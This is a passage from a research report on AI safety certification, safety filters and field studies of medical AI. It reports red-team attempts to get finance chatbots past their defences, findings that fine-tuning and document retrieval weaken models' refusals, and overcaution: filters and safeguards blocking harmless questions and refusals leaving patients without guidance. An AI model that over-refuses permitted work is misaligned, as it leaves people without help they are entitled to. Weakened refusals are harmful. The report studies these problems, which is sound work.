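In Spain, however, the certificate was a poor guide even for customers. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a survey of 5,147 organisations, 1,898 of them certified. Certified organisations had slightly fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, but the differences could have been due to chance. Their death rate was far higher, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05 in uncertified organisations. Certification was more common in industries with more accidents, which may explain the difference in deaths. The survey didn't follow organisations from before certification,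 so it can't show whether the certificates helped.

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) followed only six Iranian companies over time, three of them certified. In one certified company, the average rate fell from 15.9 to 4.9 injuries a year per 100 employees. The rate had already dropped by more than a fifth in the three years before the certification year, although preparing for the audit could have contributed to that drop. Rates at the other two certified companies hardly changed, and the researchers found no reliable effect across all six companies. They also suspected that some departments had left injuries out of the records, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification.

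This result doesn't contradict the American one. One of the two companies that hardly changed had about eight or nine injuries a year, so a 20% reduction would have prevented fewer than two. Because its yearly total ranged from 3 to 18, a change that small would have been almost impossible to see.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme, launched in 2014, that certifies organisations for basic protection against common online attacks. It began when government investigators studied attacks on several large organisations and concluded that five technical controls could have stopped them. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certifier reviews the assessment. Cyber Essentials Plus adds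 independent tests of the organisation's systems.

IASME, which runs Cyber Essentials, explains in *The reality of cyber risk* that under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, each organisation assesses its own risks and decides how much risk to accept. For Cyber Essentials, the government has made those decisions and requires the same five controls of every organisation seeking certification.

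The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it shows that an organisation can have a certified management system and still lack basic protections.

In her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (2024), Feryal Clark, then the minister for cyber security, said that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. She said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improved security. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W, attributes the figure to the company that provides the free insurance included with certification.

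According to Pye Tait Consulting, an earlier figure of 80%, based on 2022 claims, came from comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. The 92% probably comes from a similar comparison. Neither Clark nor Anne W gives the number of claims or mentions adjusting for the organisations' size or industry.

The two groups could differ in ways unrelated to the certificate. Only organisations with a turnover below £20 million qualify for the free insurance, while the uncertified customers may be larger or may have bought insurance because they expected trouble. Pye Tait Consulting also suggests that organisations that seek certification may already be more inclined to protect themselves. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations had a certificate in early 2024, so those that did were unusual.

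As an extreme case, suppose careful organisations make 1 claim per 1,000 policies, careless ones make 12.5, and only the careful ones get certified. Certified organisations would then make 92% fewer claims even if certification had no effect. Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. The free policy covers only £25,000, so a firm with better insurance might claim on its other policy instead.

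There are still good reasons to think the controls work. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, evaluated them directly and found that they seem to work well against the threats they were designed for. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation, also led by Such, in which the controls dealt with 99% of the weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, by Woods and Seymour (2023), reviewed studies of many security measures and found that the most effective was reducing the number of places where an attacker could get in, followed by installing updates quickly. Both are close to what the scheme requires.

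The wealth management firm St. James's Place began requiring its partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus in 2023, and has since seen about 80% fewer security incidents, according to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*. Because certification was mandatory, the drop is less likely to reflect only that more careful firms chose to get certified. But there was no comparison group, so other changes by the firm or its attackers could have contributed. When Pye Tait Consulting asked 315 organisations whether incidents had fallen since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers, only 8% said yes, while 35% said no and 57% couldn't tell.

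### Auditors' incentives in Gujarat

A company under audit usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules already looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and reapproval every two years, an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors for inaccurate reports.

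The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 factories, most of them in textiles. They randomly selected about half for a new system:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of measuring.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings.
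4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors presumably skipped many measurements. For particles in the air, 93% of their readings were within the legal limit, and 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the engineers measured the same factories, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely passed 29% of readings.

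The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine pollutants measured on different scales. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off power over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even with an honest auditor.

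The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually have colluded. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

AI certifiers face the same conflict of interest, which Duflo and colleagues believe exists in every market for outside audits. A large certifier has more of a reputation to protect than a small audit firm in Gujarat, but the researchers point out that in the United States, even markets with only a few large firms have not produced reliable reports without official oversight.

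Regulators that rely on AI audits, as Illinois will from 2028, could borrow the unannounced re-checks. For example, the sorter at South, the invented clinic network, misses 240 hazards a month among about 8,500 unflagged messages. Suppose South counts only the misses that patients complain about, and reports 50. If the report were right, a random sample of 500 unflagged messages would contain about three hazards. A clinician who read the sample would actually find about 14, which would be strong evidence that the report was wrong. At three minutes a message, the check would take 25 hours.

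South would meet the lenient limit it set for itself even if the count were honest. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas a certifier can do little more than refuse or withdraw a certificate.

The American injury study is the best reason to expect ISO/IEC 42001 to do some good, because OHSAS 18001 also let companies decide much for themselves and injuries still fell. But a management system improves safety partly by helping managers notice and correct failures. Employers usually find out when a worker breaks an arm, but they may not find out when a sorter misses an emergency, and then managers can't correct the failure.

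Researchers who tried to repeat the American study for AI would have the same difficulty. They could get a list of certified organisations, but AI has no equivalent of the government's injury data. Databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and use different definitions, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025).

Workplace hazards also change slowly. Falls from ladders were much the same in 2016 as in 1995. Cyber Essentials has likewise kept the same basic controls since 2014. But a vendor can replace the AI model behind a message sorter between two annual audits.

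Certification is more promising for the parts of AI safety that resemble the five Cyber Essentials controls. A scheme could require every message sorter to use an account that can't send replies or change appointments, and an auditor could check this in minutes by trying to do both. The scheme could also require hospitals to record which model version they use and to retest when it changes. A rule for how many emergencies a sorter may miss would be much harder to write.

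## Experiments on general and tailored safeguards

An experiment can compare a general safeguard with a tailored one on the same material, which is almost impossible with accident records. Most published experiments concern filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

### How researchers score a filter

The two most important measures of the filter are the share of harmful content it catches and the share of harmless content it blocks by mistake. Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 1,000 questions, of which 20 are harmful. A filter that stops 15 of the 20 and also blocks 49 of the other 980 has a catch rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would block about three harmless questions for each harmful one it stopped.

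Many papers report a single figure called F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The bank's filter has a precision of 23% and an F1 of 36%. On a test set in which half the questions were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 83%. F1 scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same test set.

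Researchers also have to decide what counts as harmful, which depends on the setting. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a medical service may want to block sexual content without blocking discussion of anatomy. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to hide large "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in the value a firm assigns to assets because of their risk. A general filter may not flag the question, although the answer could help someone mislead investors.

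Specialists can disagree about such labels too. In their data, Choi and colleagues label a question about arbitrage betting (exploiting differences between bookmakers' odds) as harmful, while acknowledging that the practice isn't always illegal. A bookmaker training its fraud team might want a chatbot to answer the question.

### General filters in finance

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests general filters in finance. Most of the researchers work at Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software. They collected 10,400 questions from four events at which participants tried to make finance chatbots misbehave. Annotators labelled 5,898 of these unsafe under rules for investment firms on matters such as confidential information, market manipulation and advice on what to buy. Specialists also wrote 649 ordinary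 business questions that no filter should block.

The researchers tested four free filters: two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's AEGIS. They ran each first with its built-in categories, then with instructions that added the financial ones.

| Filter | Unsafe questions caught, built-in categories | Ordinary questions blocked, built-in categories | Unsafe questions caught, financial categories added | Ordinary questions blocked, financial categories added |
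|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0% | 35% | 32.8% |

With the added categories, ShieldGemma blocked 35% of the unsafe questions and 33% of the ordinary ones, which is little better than blocking a third of all questions at random. The original Llama Guard performed worse when the researchers tried to tailor it.

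Part of the problem is a difference in definitions. The filters weren't designed to stop "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about an investment fund that is a problem mainly for firms whose advice regulators restrict. But the filters also did badly on subjects they were supposed to cover. With their built-in categories, they caught only 23% to 46% of the questions in a group that included violence, weapons and crime. The participants were trying to get past the chatbots' defences, so these rates may not apply to ordinary customers.

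### Local language in Singapore

People in Singapore commonly use the Singlish phrase "jump down MRT track", which refers to the city's railway, to express frustration. Most filters treat it as a serious sign of self-harm, according to *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Singlish is an English-based creole that also draws on Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. The researchers built a test called RabakBench from 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, then ran 13 filters on it.

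Results varied by language. WildGuard, a free filter, had an F1 of 79% in Singlish and 2% in Tamil. Google's Perspective API had an average F1 of 28% across the four languages. The two best, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, both averaged about 82%.

Even an F1 of 82% is lower than the roughly 87% a filter would score by flagging every text, because about 77% of the texts are unsafe. A deployer would need the false-alarm rates to tell whether the leading filters are useful. The test is also harder for some filters than others, because the researchers generated about a fifth of the Singlish texts by searching for mistakes in five filters, including OpenAI's, Amazon's and Microsoft's. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test covering seven Southeast Asian languages, criticizes RabakBench for mostly reflecting how people talk to one another on forums rather than to chatbots.

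*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small filter that Singapore's government built for local use and has put into service. On RabakBench's Singlish texts, the filter's F1 was 88%, compared with 70% for the best outside filter tested. In Tamil it reached only 67%, behind Google's Model Armor at 73%. Several researchers worked on both the filter and the test, and the same three language models labelled the data for both. LionGuard 2 could therefore have learned those models' labelling patterns as well as Singapore's slang.

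A more informative comparison kept the filter's design the same and changed its training data. The filter averaged an F1 of 80% when trained only on comments from Singapore, 45% when trained only on public English data, and 82% when trained on both. Local comments outnumbered the English texts by more than five to one in the final training set, so the quantity of data may explain part of the gap. Adding comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil, as a substitute for local data, made the filter worse.

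LionGuard 2 needed about 26,000 training texts, and its developers can retrain it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. But it can't fully replace a general filter. On a set of English texts that OpenAI published, its F1 score was 71%, compared with 82% for Llama Guard 3.

### Medicine, law and professional work

Choi and colleagues trained their filter, ExpGuard, on general material and on specialised questions from finance, medicine and law. On 2,275 expert-labelled test items, it beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% at judging questions and 15.3% at judging answers. The gain may be smaller in practice, because GPT-4o wrote the specialised questions around technical terms from Wikipedia, and real lawyers and patients often avoid those terms.

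The same prescription can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests this with 5,001 prescriptions for particular patients, covering 87 drugs. In additional tests on real-world data, two general-purpose Qwen models and the filter Qwen3Guard identified the correct hazard at most 13% of the time. MedGemma, a Google model trained on medical material, did so 89% to 93% of the time without training for this task.

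MedGemma had medical knowledge, but nobody had adapted it to a particular hospital. This suggests that a product made for a whole sector can sometimes supply most of what a general product lacks. Bisconti and Galisai hope sector profiles will do the same for standards. However, the 87 drugs are common outpatient ones, so the main test provides little evidence about cancer wards or intensive care.

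Qwen3Guard came first on RabakBench, where gpt-oss-safeguard had an almost identical average score. *SafePro* (2026) tested both on dangerous instructions given to AI agents doing professional work. Qwen3Guard detected only 10.9% of these instructions, while gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5%. A company that chose between the two using their RabakBench scores would not have known about this difference.

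*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes sending each input to whichever specialised filter suits it. This could free a deployer from relying on one filter for everything, but it adds the risk that the system chooses the wrong filter.

Catching a dangerous question also isn't always enough. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) examined general filters placed in front of medical chatbots. When a filter blocks a patient's question, the patient gets no clinical guidance. A refusal with no emergency advice could be worse than an imperfect answer for someone asking about an overdose.

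### Filters that read the deployer's own rules

Developers train a traditional filter on thousands of labelled examples, without giving it a written policy, and it learns from them what to allow. To change what it allows, they have to train it again. A newer type of filter takes the deployer's written policy as input each time it judges something, so a hospital could change a rule by editing a sentence.

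Hoover and colleagues tested their own filter of this type, DynaGuard, on 543 conversations with custom policies. Many of the rules, such as "Do not give discounts", have little to do with safety. The larger version of DynaGuard reached an F1 score of 73%, against 13% for Llama Guard 3 and 21% for WildGuard. But GPT-4o mini, a cheap general-purpose model not specially trained as a filter, reached 70%. A deployer could therefore get much of the benefit by giving its rules to an ordinary language model, although DynaGuard is faster and can run on the deployer's own computers.

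OpenAI released the filter gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. The company's technical report on the filter, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025), describes a test in which OpenAI gave the filter several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger version was correct 46% of the time, compared with 33% for the model it was made from and 43% for GPT-5, a much bigger OpenAI model.

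All-or-nothing scores understate how well filters judge any single rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presented models with 3,000 policies of about twenty rules each and asked them to list exactly which rules a conversation had broken. GPT-5.5 did best, with a perfect list in 54% of cases when the rules were independent of one another. A model that judged each of twenty rules correctly 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get the same score.

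GPT-5.5's score fell to 35% when some rules added exceptions or extra conditions to other rules, and to 13% when the policy also used invented concepts. Real policies rarely use invented concepts but contain many exceptions. For example, a hospital might let its chatbot discuss doses with nurses, but with patients only when they ask about a prescription already on file.

A filter can also fail to adjust its judgments when it is given a new policy. According to *SingGuard* (2026), filters often learn to associate certain content with a fixed label and rely on that association instead of the rules. *SingGuard* trains its filter on the same content under different policies, with different correct answers. *LPG* (2026) tests for the problem by taking conversations that broke a policy and deleting every rule they broke, so that the correct verdict becomes "safe". A filter that still answers "unsafe"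 is probably judging the content without applying the rules.

The hospital with the message sorter could run into this problem if it edited its filter's policy to let messages about self-harm through to a nurse. The filter might keep blocking them. Staff can check for this by sending the filter the same messages before and after they edit the policy.

Reading a policy also takes computing time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that in some recent launches the company used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning. To save time, OpenAI uses small, fast filters to pick out content that needs a closer look. It acknowledges that a traditional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Few clinics have that many examples, so writing a policy may be their only realistic option.

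A deployer can also write rules for the chatbot itself. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested models on 171 questions from patients who needed help with a task. The researchers told the models not to guess at what they couldn't see or move on before the patient had finished the current step. The instructions reduced errors, but errors remained common, including in newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

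### When adaptation weakens a model's refusals

Fine-tuning, in which a company trains a general-purpose model further on its own material, changes the same network that produces the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that this could weaken refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 even when the training material was harmless. The damage was smaller than with deliberately harmful material, but a company fine-tuning a model to be a better shop assistant might not think to check for it.

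More recently, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to judge content, creating a filter called gpt-oss-safeguard, and then tested how it behaved as an ordinary chatbot. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, both sizes of the model gave more unsafe answers than the original models in nine of eleven categories and fewer in the other two. In conversations about the intention to self-harm, the larger model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5% to about 14%.

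OpenAI describes the declines as minor and says the models generally perform on par with the originals. That is reasonable for most categories, but unsafe answers about self-harm nearly tripled. OpenAI doesn't recommend using the filter as a chatbot, so few users should encounter this problem. Fine-tuning also improved some results, including those on a test of social bias.

The same trade-off can appear inside a filter. Hoover and colleagues trained one version of a small model only on general safety data and another only on custom policies. The first had an F1 of 80% on a general safety test but 33% on custom policies, while the second had 68% and 75%. A third version, trained on a larger dataset split equally between the two kinds, scored 75% on the general test and 72% on custom policies, so a developer can keep most of both abilities by including general safety examples in the training.

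A company can weaken a model's refusals without any training, by having it look up relevant documents before it answers. Many chatbots do this, for example to check a shop's product information. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight became markedly less safe with the paragraphs. The share of unsafe answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

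Harmful documents were not the main cause of the unsafe answers. About 95% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer to the question, and 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came after it had read only safe paragraphs. In one case, a model turned a document on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. The researchers suspect that the models' safety training had not covered summarising documents, so the models treated the task as a request to be helpful.

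Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, staying at around 1% or less. Google's Gemma 7B also looked safe, but it had refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test, which suggests that it was often failing at the task rather than recognising danger. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. Because the models differed so much, a deployer can't assume that a model that passed its developer's tests will be safe when used with the deployer's own documents.

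The shop and the hospital could both repeat the developer's general safety tests after they adapt a model. A standard could usefully require this, since the tests already exist and would suit both.

### Turning legal requirements into tests

Guldimann and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated the broad requirements of the EU's AI Act into technical ones for language models, then chose existing tests to measure them. To measure robustness, for example, a test can reword a question and check whether the model still answers correctly. They tested twelve models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, as well as in the tests themselves.

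A buyer can use such scores to compare models, but a high score doesn't create a presumption of conformity, because COMPL-AI is not a harmonised standard. It's also uncertain how well the scores predict a model's behaviour in use.

Experiments on filters give some reason to doubt that general safeguards are enough. In their developers' own tests, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 94%, ShieldGemma 83% and AEGIS 76%. When Gehrmann and colleagues tested them on finance users' questions about violence, weapons and similar subjects, the order was reversed, with AEGIS at 58%, ShieldGemma at 55% and Llama Guard 3 at 34%. The developers used different test sets, so their scores should not have been used to rank the filters. But a bank that chose the filter with the highest published score would have chosen the one that did worst on these questions.

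General scores can still be informative when the deployment setting is close to the one tested. WildGuard averaged 86% on English tests and 79% in Singlish, which is largely English. But it scored 2% in Tamil, which a deployer could hardly have predicted from the English average.

### One correct answer and sixteen

Most tests measure how often a model answers correctly on a single try. A deployer also needs to know whether the model will keep answering correctly when other users ask nearly the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly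 four times each, for sixteen correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 percentage points apart on a single try, but 29 points apart when each must be right on every try.

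If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly. A deployer can find such errors by testing each question once. But across all 18 models, only about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong. The rest came from questions it sometimes got right, and a single test can easily miss those errors.

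Testing one wording isn't enough either. When one of the twelve best models failed any question in a family of four questions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. More computing time for reasoning helped some models considerably, but it helped much less on questions about pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

The exam exaggerates how unreliable models are in everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody asked the volunteers the same question six times.

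A general safeguard also made mistakes on the exam. Claude Opus 5.5's safety systems blocked 1.6% of its attempts at these harmless questions, which lowered its score for sixteen correct answers by more than four points. That rate might seem tolerable in a shop, but it would stop about 16 messages a week in an automated hospital process that handled 1,000.

None of these questions resembles a patient's message, so the hospital can't use the scores to predict how its sorter will perform. But it could easily use the same method. If it had 80 labelled emergencies, it could write three variants of each and run all 320 messages four times, for a total of 1,280 runs. The computing would cost little. Most of the work would be for a clinician, who would have to check that each of the 240 new messages was still as urgent as the original.

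## Field studies of AI in real settings

Even if a message sorter passed all 1,280 of those test runs, the hospital wouldn't know whether its nurses would act on the flags soon enough to help. A field study examines a tool where people use it, with their own equipment, workload and habits.

Some field studies, called validation studies, only check a tool's accuracy on new cases. For a tool that flags medical emergencies, a validation study would count how many real emergencies it flagged. An outcome study compares what happens to people with and without the tool, such as how many patients with emergencies end up in intensive care. A tool could do well in a validation study and make no difference to outcomes, for example if nurses would have spotted the same emergencies without it. Outcome studies are harder to run because they need a comparison group and enough patients for rare events to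 show up.

The cases below are all medical. Clinics already record diagnoses and follow up some patients, whereas a shop that sells kitchens seldom learns how they turned out.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2021 study led by Andrew Wong found the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

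Researchers usually summarise such a model's accuracy as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside studies of the first version of Epic's model found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covered five of Epic's prediction models, not all of them for sepsis, and found that they were less accurate in use than Epic had reported, with large differences between hospitals.

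One likely cause was that the first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises in response comes too late to be much help.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. This time, the results were close to or above Epic's own figures, which were 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version.

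To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each one above which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Cut-off score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out because the model had no usable score in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
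| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, so a standard could hardly have set one cut-off that suited all four sites.

The 60% excludes the cases in the last column, in which patients already had sepsis before their blood count result arrived. The model needs that result to give reliable scores in a patient's first hour. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases. A hospital with a slow laboratory could therefore benefit less from the same software, however well it had tuned the model.

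Even with local tuning, the model did worse at two of the four sites, both specialist centres where patients were sicker and more often developed sepsis after admission. The study cannot show how much the tuning helped, because the new version also differs from the old one in design and inputs, and no site ran the new version untuned.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the model's second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. This avoided a weakness in Wong and colleagues' study, where an alert could prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Across 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers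 used. A standard that fixed one definition would prevent developers from choosing the one that gave the highest result.

Even with one definition, the AUROC depended heavily on which patients and scores the researchers counted. About two thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and most of these patients were easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Counting only patients admitted from the emergency department lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician ordered a lactic acid test, which often means the clinician already suspects sepsis. At a cut-off that caught 82% of cases, staff would have had to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

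None of these studies measured whether the model saved lives. Wong and colleagues report that 95 health care organisations used the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the first.

### An eye-screening tool in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retina specialists, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. The site also reports that Google's AI system for detecting this damage in photographs of the eye already had a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets the EU's legal requirements.

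For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in eleven Thai clinics. They found that the system required better images than the clinics could produce. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* describes poor lighting, photographs that the system could not grade, network delays and rescheduled appointments.

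Having a model reject poor photographs is a sensible general safeguard, because a guess could miss disease. But in a clinic without suitable lighting, the same rule can leave many patients without a result, and some of them may not return for a second visit. Making Google's model better at recognising disease would not necessarily have solved this problem, and a better room for taking photographs might have helped more.

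A larger study of Google's system had more favourable results. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The system gave its results during the visit and was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. This is some evidence that a model can read images accurately without a separate version for each clinic.

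Retina specialists still checked every image as a safety measure. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons including ungradable photographs and poor eyesight as well as disease. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, mentions slow internet connections and problems with cameras and their operators. The two studies are compatible because Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues mainly measured how well the system read photographs, while Beede and colleagues studied what it took to get a usable photograph and act on the result.

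### An AI assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult checks the clinical officer's notes during a visit and looks for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built and tested the tool with OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis.

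In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can overrule it.

The model behind the tool was OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, with no extra training. Penda did its tailoring in the instructions and the software around the model:

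- It added Kenyan treatment guidelines, information about local diseases and examples of what should trigger each colour.
- It made missing vital signs a red alert, but relaxed the rules on missing details of a patient's history, because the model was raising too many alerts.
- It had planned to run the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then clinicians had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change their minds, so Penda moved the check earlier.
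- It rewrote the code after staff watched clinicians at work and found that advice was arriving too late. The average wait fell to under three seconds.

Pre-launch testing did not reveal the last problem, which appeared only when many clinicians used the tool at once.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

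The study's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The physicians who rated the visits evidently applied a strict standard, and they often disagreed with one another. They saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement could be better record-keeping rather than better care. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

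The effect was much smaller at first. In February, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and showed each clinician how their response to alerts compared with others'. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the share that would have ended with one in the other group stayed at about 40%.

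In those early weeks, a baby died after coming in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. The model's advice was right, but Penda's software did not always show alerts on screen at that time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw these.

Korom and colleagues treat the larger effect from March as evidence that coaching helps. But Penda had also been speeding up the software and adjusting the alerts in the preceding weeks, and clinicians had more time to get used to the tool. The comparison group received neither the tool nor the coaching, so the 13% is the combined effect of both.

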